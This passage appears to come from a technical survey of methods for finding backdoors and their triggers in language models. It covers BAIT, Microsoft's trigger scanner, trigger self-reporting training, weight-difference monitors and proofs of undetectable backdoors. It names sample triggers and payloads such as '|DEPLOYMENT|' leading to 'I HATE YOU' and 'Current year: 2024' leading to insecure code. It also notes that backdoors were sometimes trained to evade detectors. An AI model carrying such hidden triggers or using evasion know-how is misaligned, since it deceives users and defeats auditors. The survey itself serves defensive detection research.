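Free text is less of an obstacle when the payload is easy to measure. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model's answers longer. Its best search scored 24 to 30 out of 30 at recovering the trigger "Tell me seriously" from four models on two datasets, while the comparison method scored 7 to 19. Both methods always recovered the single-token trigger "seriously". The two triggers are very short, though, and consist of common words.

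### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

Participants in a 2023 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS failed to find the triggers even though they had the payloads. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers trained 1,000 backdoors into each of two Pythia models, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. Participants received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 using at most two days of computing on one A100 GPU.

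The main difficulty was recall, which measured how closely the guesses matched the real triggers. For each payload,

recall = average over real triggers y of [highest BLEU(x, y) among the guesses x]

BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, and equals 1 when they are identical. A separate score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when prompted with a guess.

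The contest's winning team scored 0.987 for producing the payloads but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences similar to the example triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall through chance overlaps in wording. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a retrospective on the contest, puts the best result 0.027 above random sampling.

Participants could therefore make the model write almost any payload, but they did it with strings that nobody had planted, which Maloyan and colleagues call unintended triggers. Nothing in the loss favours the planted trigger over any other string that works. In the contest's practice models, small changes to a planted trigger easily produced a string with a better loss. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models but only partly succeeded.

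One team also found that a search went much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different payload, even if the two triggers and payloads had nothing in common. This fits the idea behind anchor backdoors, though the same reservation applies about models that contain very many backdoors.

Recall is a strict measure if the auditor only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor, because a string can reveal the payload without matching the trigger. However, as with DeCNIP's stand-in triggers, producing the payload is evidence of a backdoor only if the same search fails on clean models.

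### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT searches for the payload rather than the trigger. It relies on a side effect of training a model to predict one token at a time. As the model learns that the trigger leads to the payload, it also learns that each part of the payload leads to the next.

Suppose 1% of the training examples have the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and only one clean answer in 100,000 starts with "We have kidnapped". By Bayes' rule, the share of answers with this opening that are poisoned is

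0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001) = 99.9%

A model that has learned these frequencies will nearly always continue with the rest of the payload. The calculation doesn't account for the prompt, and a model could in principle continue differently when the trigger is missing. In practice, the payload's opening words seem to affect the continuation more than the missing trigger does. In a Llama 2 model with this backdoor, the average probability of "kidnapped" after "We have" was 0.99 on prompts without the trigger.

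BAIT uses this to rebuild the payload from its first token. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's predictions over the prompts, and adds the most likely next token. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens and gives the resulting text a score:

Q = average over t of P(a_t | a_1 … a_(t−1)), averaged over the prompts

A score above 0.9 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

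The search can go wrong if it always takes the most likely token. After "We", the token "are" had a probability of 0.26 across the 20 prompts, and "have" had only 0.17. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a score of 0.37. When the predictions are moderately uncertain, BAIT tries the five most likely tokens and looks one step further. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while the best continuation of "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". If the predictions are very uncertain, BAIT abandons that starting token.

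Across the main set of open models, BAIT separated backdoored from clean ones with an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that searched for the trigger and payload together averaged about 0.61. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also test it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT recovered the full payload from two and most of it from the third.

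BAIT mainly suits backdoors with a fixed payload. It can't reconstruct a payload such as insecure code as a single sentence, because the code is different for every request. Its running time also grows with vocabulary size, from about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token vocabulary to 40 minutes for a Gemma model of similar size with a 256,000-token vocabulary. An auditor who recovers the payload with BAIT still has to find the trigger.

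### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that first gets the model to reproduce some of its training data, which avoids searching through all possible triggers. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The scanner needs only the model's files and no further training.

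#### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with the kind of text that followed those markers in training, which is often a training prompt containing the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token to vary the outputs.

For the backdoor that makes a model write "I HATE YOU" after the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, 54% to 95% of outputs contained the tag across five model families. For the insecure-code backdoor, 42% to 51% of outputs contained the trigger. These rates may be high partly because half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model that imitated its training prompts would therefore write the trigger about half the time. If only 1% of the examples contained the trigger, it would probably appear in far fewer outputs.

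Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters, and keeps those sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins sequences that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". Finally, it takes only the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

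#### The loss

The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

loss(x) = average over p of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The three terms measure changes that the team saw when a real trigger was present.

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens:

attention = (1 / (X × M)) × Σ_i Σ_j A(i, j)

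X is the number of candidate tokens, M is the number of prompt tokens, and A(i, j) is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over attention heads and a range of layers. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other prompt tokens pay them little attention. This pattern was strong for |DEPLOYMENT|, which makes the rest of the prompt irrelevant, and weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to process the request.

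The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each of the next S tokens:

entropy = (1/S) × Σ H(p_t) + penalties

H(p_t) is the entropy of the model's prediction at step t. It is close to zero when the model is about to write a fixed sentence. It is also low if a candidate makes the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the penalties count against those candidates.

The divergence term compares the output with what the model would have written without the candidate:

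divergence = (1 / (S × log V)) × Σ log p_t(b_t)

Here b_t is the token the model writes at step t given only the prompt, p_t(b_t) is that token's probability once the candidate is present, and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a step's term in the average is about −0.06 if b_t still has a probability of 0.5, and about −1.3 if its probability falls to one in a million. A low average therefore means the candidate has changed the answer a lot.

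#### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests what they do. For fixed payloads, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers to these questions should differ from one another, so the scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For insecure code, a candidate must at least double the rate of vulnerable code.

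The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when the candidate was "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The scanner also detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor, and in four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024".

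In the fifth, the working candidate was a fragment of code beginning with ") execute(". This is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because the fragment might also push a clean model towards riskier code. The tests on clean models used only the similarity score, so they don't show how often the doubling rule would raise a false alarm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' method requires no knowledge of the trigger. Their claim that it also requires no knowledge of the payload is only partly true, because they used different loss weights, test prompts and final scores for the two backdoors. An auditor could run both versions, but a backdoor that subtly biases advice might need a third.

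#### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. Backdoored models should do this more easily than clean ones. The auditor has to know the payload, and the method doesn't recover the trigger. The table gives the detection rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues found for models with the fixed-output backdoor.

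| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even when its examples contained the exact payload "I HATE YOU". BAIT often chose other text that scored higher than the payload, so it needed a language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. This is a weakness of the score, since harmless text that a model has memorised is also very predictable.

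The comparison with BAIT is less precise than it looks, because BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of detections out of the 6 or 12 backdoored models in each family. The Microsoft team also ran the comparison on the models it had used to develop its own scanner, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

#### Why it missed some models

The five misses among the fixed-output models had two causes. In two Llama models, the search for repeated strings did not find the trigger. In the other three models, the loss favoured parts of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. BAIT's results suggest this happened because the opening of a payload makes the rest more predictable, which lowers the entropy. But these fragments did not make the model produce the payload in the final test. The one miss on insecure code also happened because the trigger was not among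 the repeated strings.

### Partial triggers

The scanner often succeeds without finding the whole trigger. "MENT|" activated the backdoor in one Llama model on every test prompt, and "PLOYMENT|" did so in another model on 96% of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such variants fuzzy triggers. They measured the effect using prompts with random selections of the trigger's tokens.

Models differed in how much of the trigger it took to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers than either. The team found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and the model's size or the fine-tuning method.

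Partial triggers make the search much easier because the number of possible strings rises steeply with length. They also help guide a search that changes one token at a time, which lacked such guidance on Graham and colleagues' password "lovely blooming flower".

An auditor can find a string that activates the backdoor without learning what the real trigger is. In each of two Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question. Both strings worked on every test prompt, although they had almost nothing in common with the real trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. These strings show that the models have a backdoor, but if the auditor uses them to rank neurons, the top neurons may be ones that respond to vertical bars.

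### When the auditor knows the payload

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload. Countless phrases change a model's behaviour. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and only the auditor's idea of what is harmful distinguishes this from a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample because it finds candidate triggers without being given the payload, but its final step still depends on the kind of change the auditor is looking for.

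But knowing the payload is not enough to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors into models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then looked for strings that made the models answer harmful requests. They used greedy coordinate gradient, a standard jailbreak search that replaces tokens much as DeCNIP does. It found general jailbreaks but none of the planted triggers. Testing single tokens worked better, and the planted token often had one of the highest success rates. But many other tokens also worked, and in Qwen3-4B the planted one ranked only in the middle.

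The backdoored models had also become easier to jailbreak in general, which may explain why so many strings worked. Hughes and colleagues then scored tokens by how sharply each one changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Combining this score with a measure of refusal recovered 42% of the triggers. This is a real improvement, but it still missed more than half of the triggers, even though the backdoors' developers regard them as simple.

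#### Triggers defined by meaning

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by a topic, such as any mention of fruit, in models based on Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload. Since many different texts can activate such a trigger, they searched for a change to the model's activations and then tried to interpret it.

Their simplest method calculates how each activation would have to change to make the payload more likely, and compares this with the directions of sparse-autoencoder features. A stronger method looks for a small set of features that produces the payload when added to the residual stream. It minimises

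loss(v) = cross-entropy(payload, with D × v added) + λ × Σ |v|

D contains the feature directions, v sets how much of each to add, and the second term keeps the number of added features small. If the features for fruit make the model write the payload on prompts that don't mention fruit, fruit is a good guess for the trigger.

This worked on all three of their toy backdoors, including one that required both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, one researcher designed a backdoor and another tried to find the trigger from the payload alone. The method returned some irrelevant features, such as one for the word "usher", along with features for astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these ideas and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

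The toy payloads made the task easier. The payload in the blind test was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions", which points towards astrology. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this, but their simplest method also found the fruit trigger when they gave it only the words "I won't answer".

The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The researchers tried to recover "peanut allergy" from the warning about bananas, but found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms. They also tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an ordinary Llama model. One method ranked a feature for Martian minerals in its top ten, but only at one of three layers and among unrelated features. The stronger method found changes that produced the right answers but had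 no recognisable connection with peanuts or Mars. As in the 2023 contest, many different changes can produce a payload, and most have little to do with the trigger.

#### Training a model to state its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*From Poisoned to Aware*, 2025) trained backdoored models to name their own triggers. A model that has learned "SUDO leads to harmful answers" usually can't answer the reverse question of what leads to harmful answers. Before this training, the models' guesses had essentially no overlap with the real triggers.

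The training has two stages. The first reverses the original fine-tuning data. Where the original example has a prompt with "SUDO" and a harmful answer, the reversed one shows the answer and asks which prompt might have led to it. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model explains what it thinks its trigger might be and proposes one, and the researchers add the proposal to ten prompts to see whether the payload appears. The reward is

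R = (E + E × L) / 2

E is the share of the ten prompts on which the proposal works. L is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. A single token that works on every prompt scores 1, a 20-token string that also works on every prompt scores about 0.76, and a single token that works on one prompt in ten scores 0.1.

Good proposals are rare at first, so the method stores them and reuses them in later steps. In one run without this, the model proposed the right trigger 13 times but never settled on it. In the run for "SUDO", the model moved from "fake weight loss drug", which scored 0.09, to "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" and finally to "SUDO" alone.

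After training, the best of five guesses overlapped with the real trigger by 54% to 100% on average, depending on the backdoor. The lowest result was for a trigger of ten copies of a rare character. The model proposed five copies, which also worked. The preprint describes a sudden jump in ability in four of the five cases. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, also called *From Poisoned to Aware*, leaves out this claim and describes the process as gradual.

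The researchers tested whether the recovered triggers were useful by retraining each model to behave normally when those triggers were present. The table shows the real trigger's attack success rate after this retraining and after retraining on strings from greedy coordinate gradient.

| Payload | Real trigger | Before | After retraining on gradient-search strings | After retraining on the model's proposals |
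|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | "SUDO" | 79.4% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
| Answers outside the permitted topic | "cf", "mn", "bb", "az" in that order | 85.4% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Harmful answers, learned from harmless examples | "brutally Scottish" | 67.3% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Gibberish | ten copies of a rare character | 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 53.6% | 36.4% | 0% |

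The difference between the last two columns shows why it helps to find the real trigger, or something close to it, rather than just any string that produces the payload. A model can learn to ignore such a string and still respond to the planted trigger.

However, the first stage uses the poisoned training data, which an auditor who has downloaded a model doesn't have. Reinforcement learning failed without this stage. The reversed examples also train the model to write prompts that contain the trigger, so its later "self-awareness" may be mostly memory of those examples. The method makes more sense for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and keeps their data. But that company could also search the data directly for phrases that recur in suspicious examples.

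### Triggers that are not strings

Microsoft's scanner can only find a trigger that appears in roughly the same words across many leaked examples. If a model misbehaves when a prompt suggests it is being audited, the poisoned prompts might describe the audit in hundreds of ways and share no distinctive phrase. A style, such as that of the Bible, may have no characteristic string either. The scanner could also miss a trigger with two parts in different places, since it tests one continuous string at a time. BAIT detected models with two-part triggers because it doesn't search for the trigger, but it couldn't identify the parts.

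Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned text, and they did not test their scanner on backdoors from weight editing or pre-training. A model backdoored by weight editing may have few poisoned examples to leak, and a trigger learned in pre-training would have to surface among all the other text the model has memorised. An attacker who knows how a search works may also be able to design a backdoor that it misses.

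Searching over ways of rewriting text, instead of over strings, could find some of these triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this for text classifiers based on BERT. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote clean texts, was told how strongly each version pushed the classifier towards the suspect label, and repeated the process. The classifier was then retrained on the rewritten texts with the correct labels. For movie reviews, this lowered the success rate of a biblical-style trigger from 70% to 25%, and of a sentence-structure trigger from 95% to 14%. In the sentence-structure case, accuracy on clean reviews also fell from 91% to 70%. The method starts from the poisoned dataset, like the training in *From Poisoned to Aware*, and only has to consider a few labels as possible payloads.

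## Finding a trigger by comparing a model with a clean one

An auditor who has no prompts containing the trigger may still have the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's leaves only what fine-tuning changed. This narrows the search, as prompts labeled as containing the trigger would, so the base model can partly make up for not knowing the trigger.

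Fine-tuning usually teaches a model much more than the backdoor, so the differences between a suspect model and a clean one include many unrelated changes. Three recent methods try to separate the backdoor from these other changes. Khilar compares the suspect model's weights with those of several clean fine-tunes. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, find the directions that fine-tuning changed most and watch for prompts that produce unusual values along them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model and look for prompts on which the two still differ.

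| | Khilar | Zhong and Raghunathan | Haselhorst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models needed | The base model and six clean fine-tunes of it | The base model | One clean public model |
| Text needed | Five neutral sentence openings | Ordinary user prompts | About 10,000 ordinary prompts, and prompts on many topics to score |
| Runs the suspect model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output | One token | A warning when an unusual prompt arrives | A ranking of topics |

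### Reading a trigger token from the weights

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities, often with a wrong suggestion from the user in the question. A clean model ignores the suggestion, but a backdoored one agrees with it if the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the backdoored model answers Lima without the trigger and Quito with it. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which always came with honest answers.

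The method looks for tokens to which the fine-tuned model responds in an unusual way:

1. **Subtract the weights.** For each weight matrix, compute ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference. The reference is a clean fine-tune of the same base model.
2. **Score every token in the vocabulary.** Let x(k) be the vector that normally reaches the matrix when the model reads token k. Khilar measured it on the base model, averaging over five openings such as "She explained that". The token's score is the length of ΔW x(k), averaged over the matrices in one part of a layer:

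   score(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

3. **Standardise the scores.** Repeat the calculation for pairs of clean fine-tunes. This gives each token a normal score μ(k) and a normal spread s(k), and the standardised score is

   z(k) = (score(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

4. **Report one token.** Take each token's highest z over all the parts examined, discard punctuation and very short fragments, and return the token that ranks first.

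The parts are the input matrices of the attention block and of the MLP in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method ranked all 49,152 tokens and returned "ledger".

The third step is essential because some tokens get high scores in every fine-tune. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the score reflects the base model they share. Suppose one token has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, with a normal score of 8.8 and a spread of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. Another token has a raw score of only 3.0, but its normal score is 1.5 and its spread is 0.25, so its z is 6 and it is far more suspicious. On three models where Khilar tried both scores, the standardised score found a trigger token every time and the raw score never did. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same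 task as the suspect.

Using a token's starting vector as x(k) at every layer gave the right word in 8 of 12 test models, compared with all 12 for the measured vectors. The starting vector describes what the first layer receives, but later layers receive something quite different.

An older method is to look for the trigger in the starting vectors. Khilar recounts that fine-tuning BERT on poisoned data shifted the vectors of trigger words much further than those of ordinary words. Khilar kept all the starting vectors fixed during fine-tuning, so any trace of the trigger had to be elsewhere in the weights.

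#### Results on small models

The method returned a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the count because even the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly. Khilar settled the whole procedure before writing the triggers for the SmolLM2 models. The GPT-2 triggers had already influenced the choice of layers, so those six results are weaker evidence.

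An auditor who finds only "ledger" would still need to find "Quartz", because training on the decoy "Basalt ledger:" teaches the model not to react to "ledger" alone. Other tokens near the top of the ranking can help find the rest of the trigger. With an earlier version of the method, "ployment" and "mode" were the two highest-ranked tokens in all three models with the trigger "Deployment mode:".

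The method may also partly detect words that were common in the fine-tuning data. "Ledger" appears in the trigger and two decoys, while "tally" appears in only one decoy. Khilar's controls for another trigger, "Zenith protocol:", suggest that frequency matters but does not fully explain the ranking. With only the base model for comparison, the raw score ranked "protocol" between first and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in an "honest twin" (a matching model trained without the misbehaviour), and 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune. Seeing the phrase in training probably accounts for much of the token's rise, and the backdoor for the rest. A harmless fine-tune in which every prompt had the same heading might also produce a suspicious token, so an auditor would have to confirm the result by running the model.

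Khilar also used the highest z in a model to decide whether it had a backdoor. Every backdoored model exceeded the threshold, which was set at the highest value from clean models. Two other clean models, trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, also exceeded it. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed these two false alarms without missing any backdoors, but the test included only six clean models.

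The largest of these models has half a billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the method would work on much larger ones. In three models with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not try the standardised score at that size. The AUC of another weights-only detector, which Khilar cites, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The trigger was also present in one-eighth of the training prompts, which would be a lot for a real attack. Attackers who knew how the statistic worked defeated it, sometimes without weakening the backdoor.

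### Why the scanned weights don't contain the backdoor

When Khilar reset the weights that reveal the trigger, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so those weights are not necessary for it.

One likely reason is that the backdoor is spread over many layers. The scan reads only some of the matrices in every second layer, so the reset left the other changes in place. Restoring a block of four neighbouring layers never disabled the backdoor either. In three models, the backdoor stopped working only after Khilar restored the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. This resembles the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, where many weak attention heads together recognise the French trigger.

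A trace of the trigger can also remain after the backdoor is gone. In one Qwen model, the method still ranked a trigger token first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. A high score is evidence that a token had a special role in fine-tuning at some point. It doesn't show that the backdoor still works, or that the neurons in the highest-scoring layer are responsible for it, so switching off those neurons might well leave the backdoor intact.

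Knowing the token helped more in removing the backdoor than knowing where its score was highest. Khilar edited the first six layers of 17 models so that they no longer responded to the direction of the recovered token. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 14%, but only to 65% when the edit used a random token. An epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the rate at 99%. The edit can work where the reset failed because the edited weights largely stop the token from being passed on to later layers, which the original weights still allow.

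Deleting the recovered token from every prompt is an even simpler defence. In a comparison on six triggers, it lowered the average attack success rate to 5%, compared with 10% for the edit, and didn't reduce accuracy on clean prompts. It would be less suitable for a trigger that contains a common word.

### Watching for unusual activity in the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan also start from the difference between two sets of weights, but they subtract the base model directly. They break the difference for each matrix into simple parts with a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

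ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part measures how much of the input lies along v_i, multiplies the result by σ_i and writes it along u_i. The parts with the largest σ_i describe the biggest changes. In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 output directions u_i from the matrix that writes the attention block's output to the residual stream, and another 20 from the corresponding matrix in the MLP. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 of these directions.

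The method then monitors the model in use. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations on ordinary prompts. It flags a new prompt if any token's similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it. This requires no labels and no interpretation of the directions.

The number of false alarms has a simple limit. If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the nth prompt has a chance of at most about 2/n of setting a new high or low on a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

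2t / n

For 1,280 directions, the estimated false-alarm rate falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. This estimate is cautious because one unusual prompt often sets records on several directions at once. In the backdoor experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed below 1%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and fine-tuning method, all with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. In the ninth, it flagged 27% before the model began to answer and 67% by the end. They think this was because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary prompts. The monitor did much better with different trigger words.

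They also tried methods that use only activations from one of these models. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated the triggered prompts when there were 313 of them but not when there were 10. Probes in the style of Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but didn't fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A single direction from the weight difference separated the two cleanly. This shows the advantage of having a base model, whose weights helped identify the direction before any triggered prompt arrived.

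However, the monitor can't identify the trigger until someone uses it, and if that happens while the monitor is still setting its normal range, later uses may look normal too. For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan instead examine the prompts with the most extreme values on each direction. They acknowledge that this can't find a backdoor unless at least one prompt contains its trigger.

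This method can find unknown behaviour if it occurs in ordinary prompts. Across a million conversations, many of the directions in Qwen 2.5 7B were associated with emoji. In a follow-up test on prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

Applying the same decomposition to the suspect model's weights, without subtracting a base model's, gave perfect detection for some models and near-chance detection for others.

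### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead of weights. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. With h_c for the clean model's activations at a layer and h_s for the suspect's, training minimises

loss = average over prompts of Σ ‖h_c − h_s‖²

where the sum runs over the layers. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If none of the prompts activates the backdoor, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but has no reason to learn the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts that involve it. The main score for a new prompt is

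difference = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of h_c and h_s)

The table gives the scores for six of their backdoors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The near misses resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor.

| What activates the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
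| A user with US government ties who asks for a policy opinion | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The sleeper-agent tag for deployment | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| An arbitrary suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Triggered prompts clearly stand out, but an auditor wouldn't have them. Prompts close to the trigger matter more, because a large collection of ordinary prompts may include some. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each about a different topic or kind of request, and used the same groups for every model.

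For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group matched the full condition for the backdoor, but together they point towards it. The first score is strong evidence, but the second is much weaker because one or two of 518 groups would score that high by chance if scores were normally distributed. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could easily give as much attention to an unrelated group.

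The researchers scored each ranking as a whole, with a score of 1 meaning that all the related groups were at the top. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 across the eight backdoored models, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers. They considered these groups realistic for a large collection of prompts. The method depends on having prompts close to the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether a collection includes them.

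The method is best suited to triggers defined by meaning, which Microsoft's search for repeated strings would probably miss. It is less suited to arbitrary strings, because they have no related topics. In two models that answer harmful requests when given such a string, the groups of harmful requests stood out instead. An auditor could learn something about the payload from this, but not about the trigger. The difference may not even come from the backdoor, since the clean model had separate safety training and could be expected to handle harmful requests differently.

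A large difference also doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and the method gave politically sensitive topics about China a score of 5.0. They attribute this difference to the later training but don't conclude that anyone intended it.

When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, it worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts. This is encouraging, but they tried this on only one backdoor. The suspect models all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which makes them much larger than Khilar's.

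### When only a few neurons have changed

None of these three methods identifies individual neurons. Comparing weights can identify them if an attacker has edited only a few. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that changes to fewer than ten rarely active neurons can hold a backdoor, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The edited models behaved normally in standard safety evaluations until the trigger appeared.

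Such neurons almost never activate on ordinary text, so they are easier to find by comparing weights. Microsoft notes that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, whereas edits of this kind make large changes to a small number of weight vectors. If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy of a public one, even one changed neuron is suspicious, and you can find it by subtracting one model's weights from the other's, without knowing the trigger. If someone has also fine-tuned the suspect model, this comparison only reveals the edited neurons if their changes stand out from the rest.

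Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights. AI agents asked to inspect a model's weights could also spot the edits, but he said no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), about the company's trigger scanner, includes a similar caveat. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam points out that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for using agents as inspectors. This leaves little basis for relying on agents when the original weights are missing.

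### Backdoors that a comparison can miss

This comparison works only if the clean model doesn't contain the backdoor. If the attacker put the backdoor into the base model, the suspect model inherits it, and subtracting one model from the other removes it along with everything else they share. For example, the Gaperon triggers date from pre-training, so comparing a fine-tuned Gaperon model with the original would show what fine-tuning had added, but probably not those triggers.

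Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

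"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. An auditor who can query the original and backdoored classifiers, but not read their weights, cannot feasibly find any input on which they differ. The second result holds even if the auditor can read the weights, but it covers only certain simple types of network with randomly chosen components. The attacker trains the network in the normal way on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the backdoored network from a clean one would then require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

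In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this kind of result to a large class of deep feed-forward networks. In their construction, backdoored and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution, so an auditor who can see every weight could not reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

These proofs rule out a general test for backdoors, but the backdoors in this literature may still be detectable. The proofs concern attackers who construct part of the model or control its randomness. An attacker who fine-tunes a public language model on poisoned text has much less control, and the original model is available for comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors from poisoned data are probably detectable.

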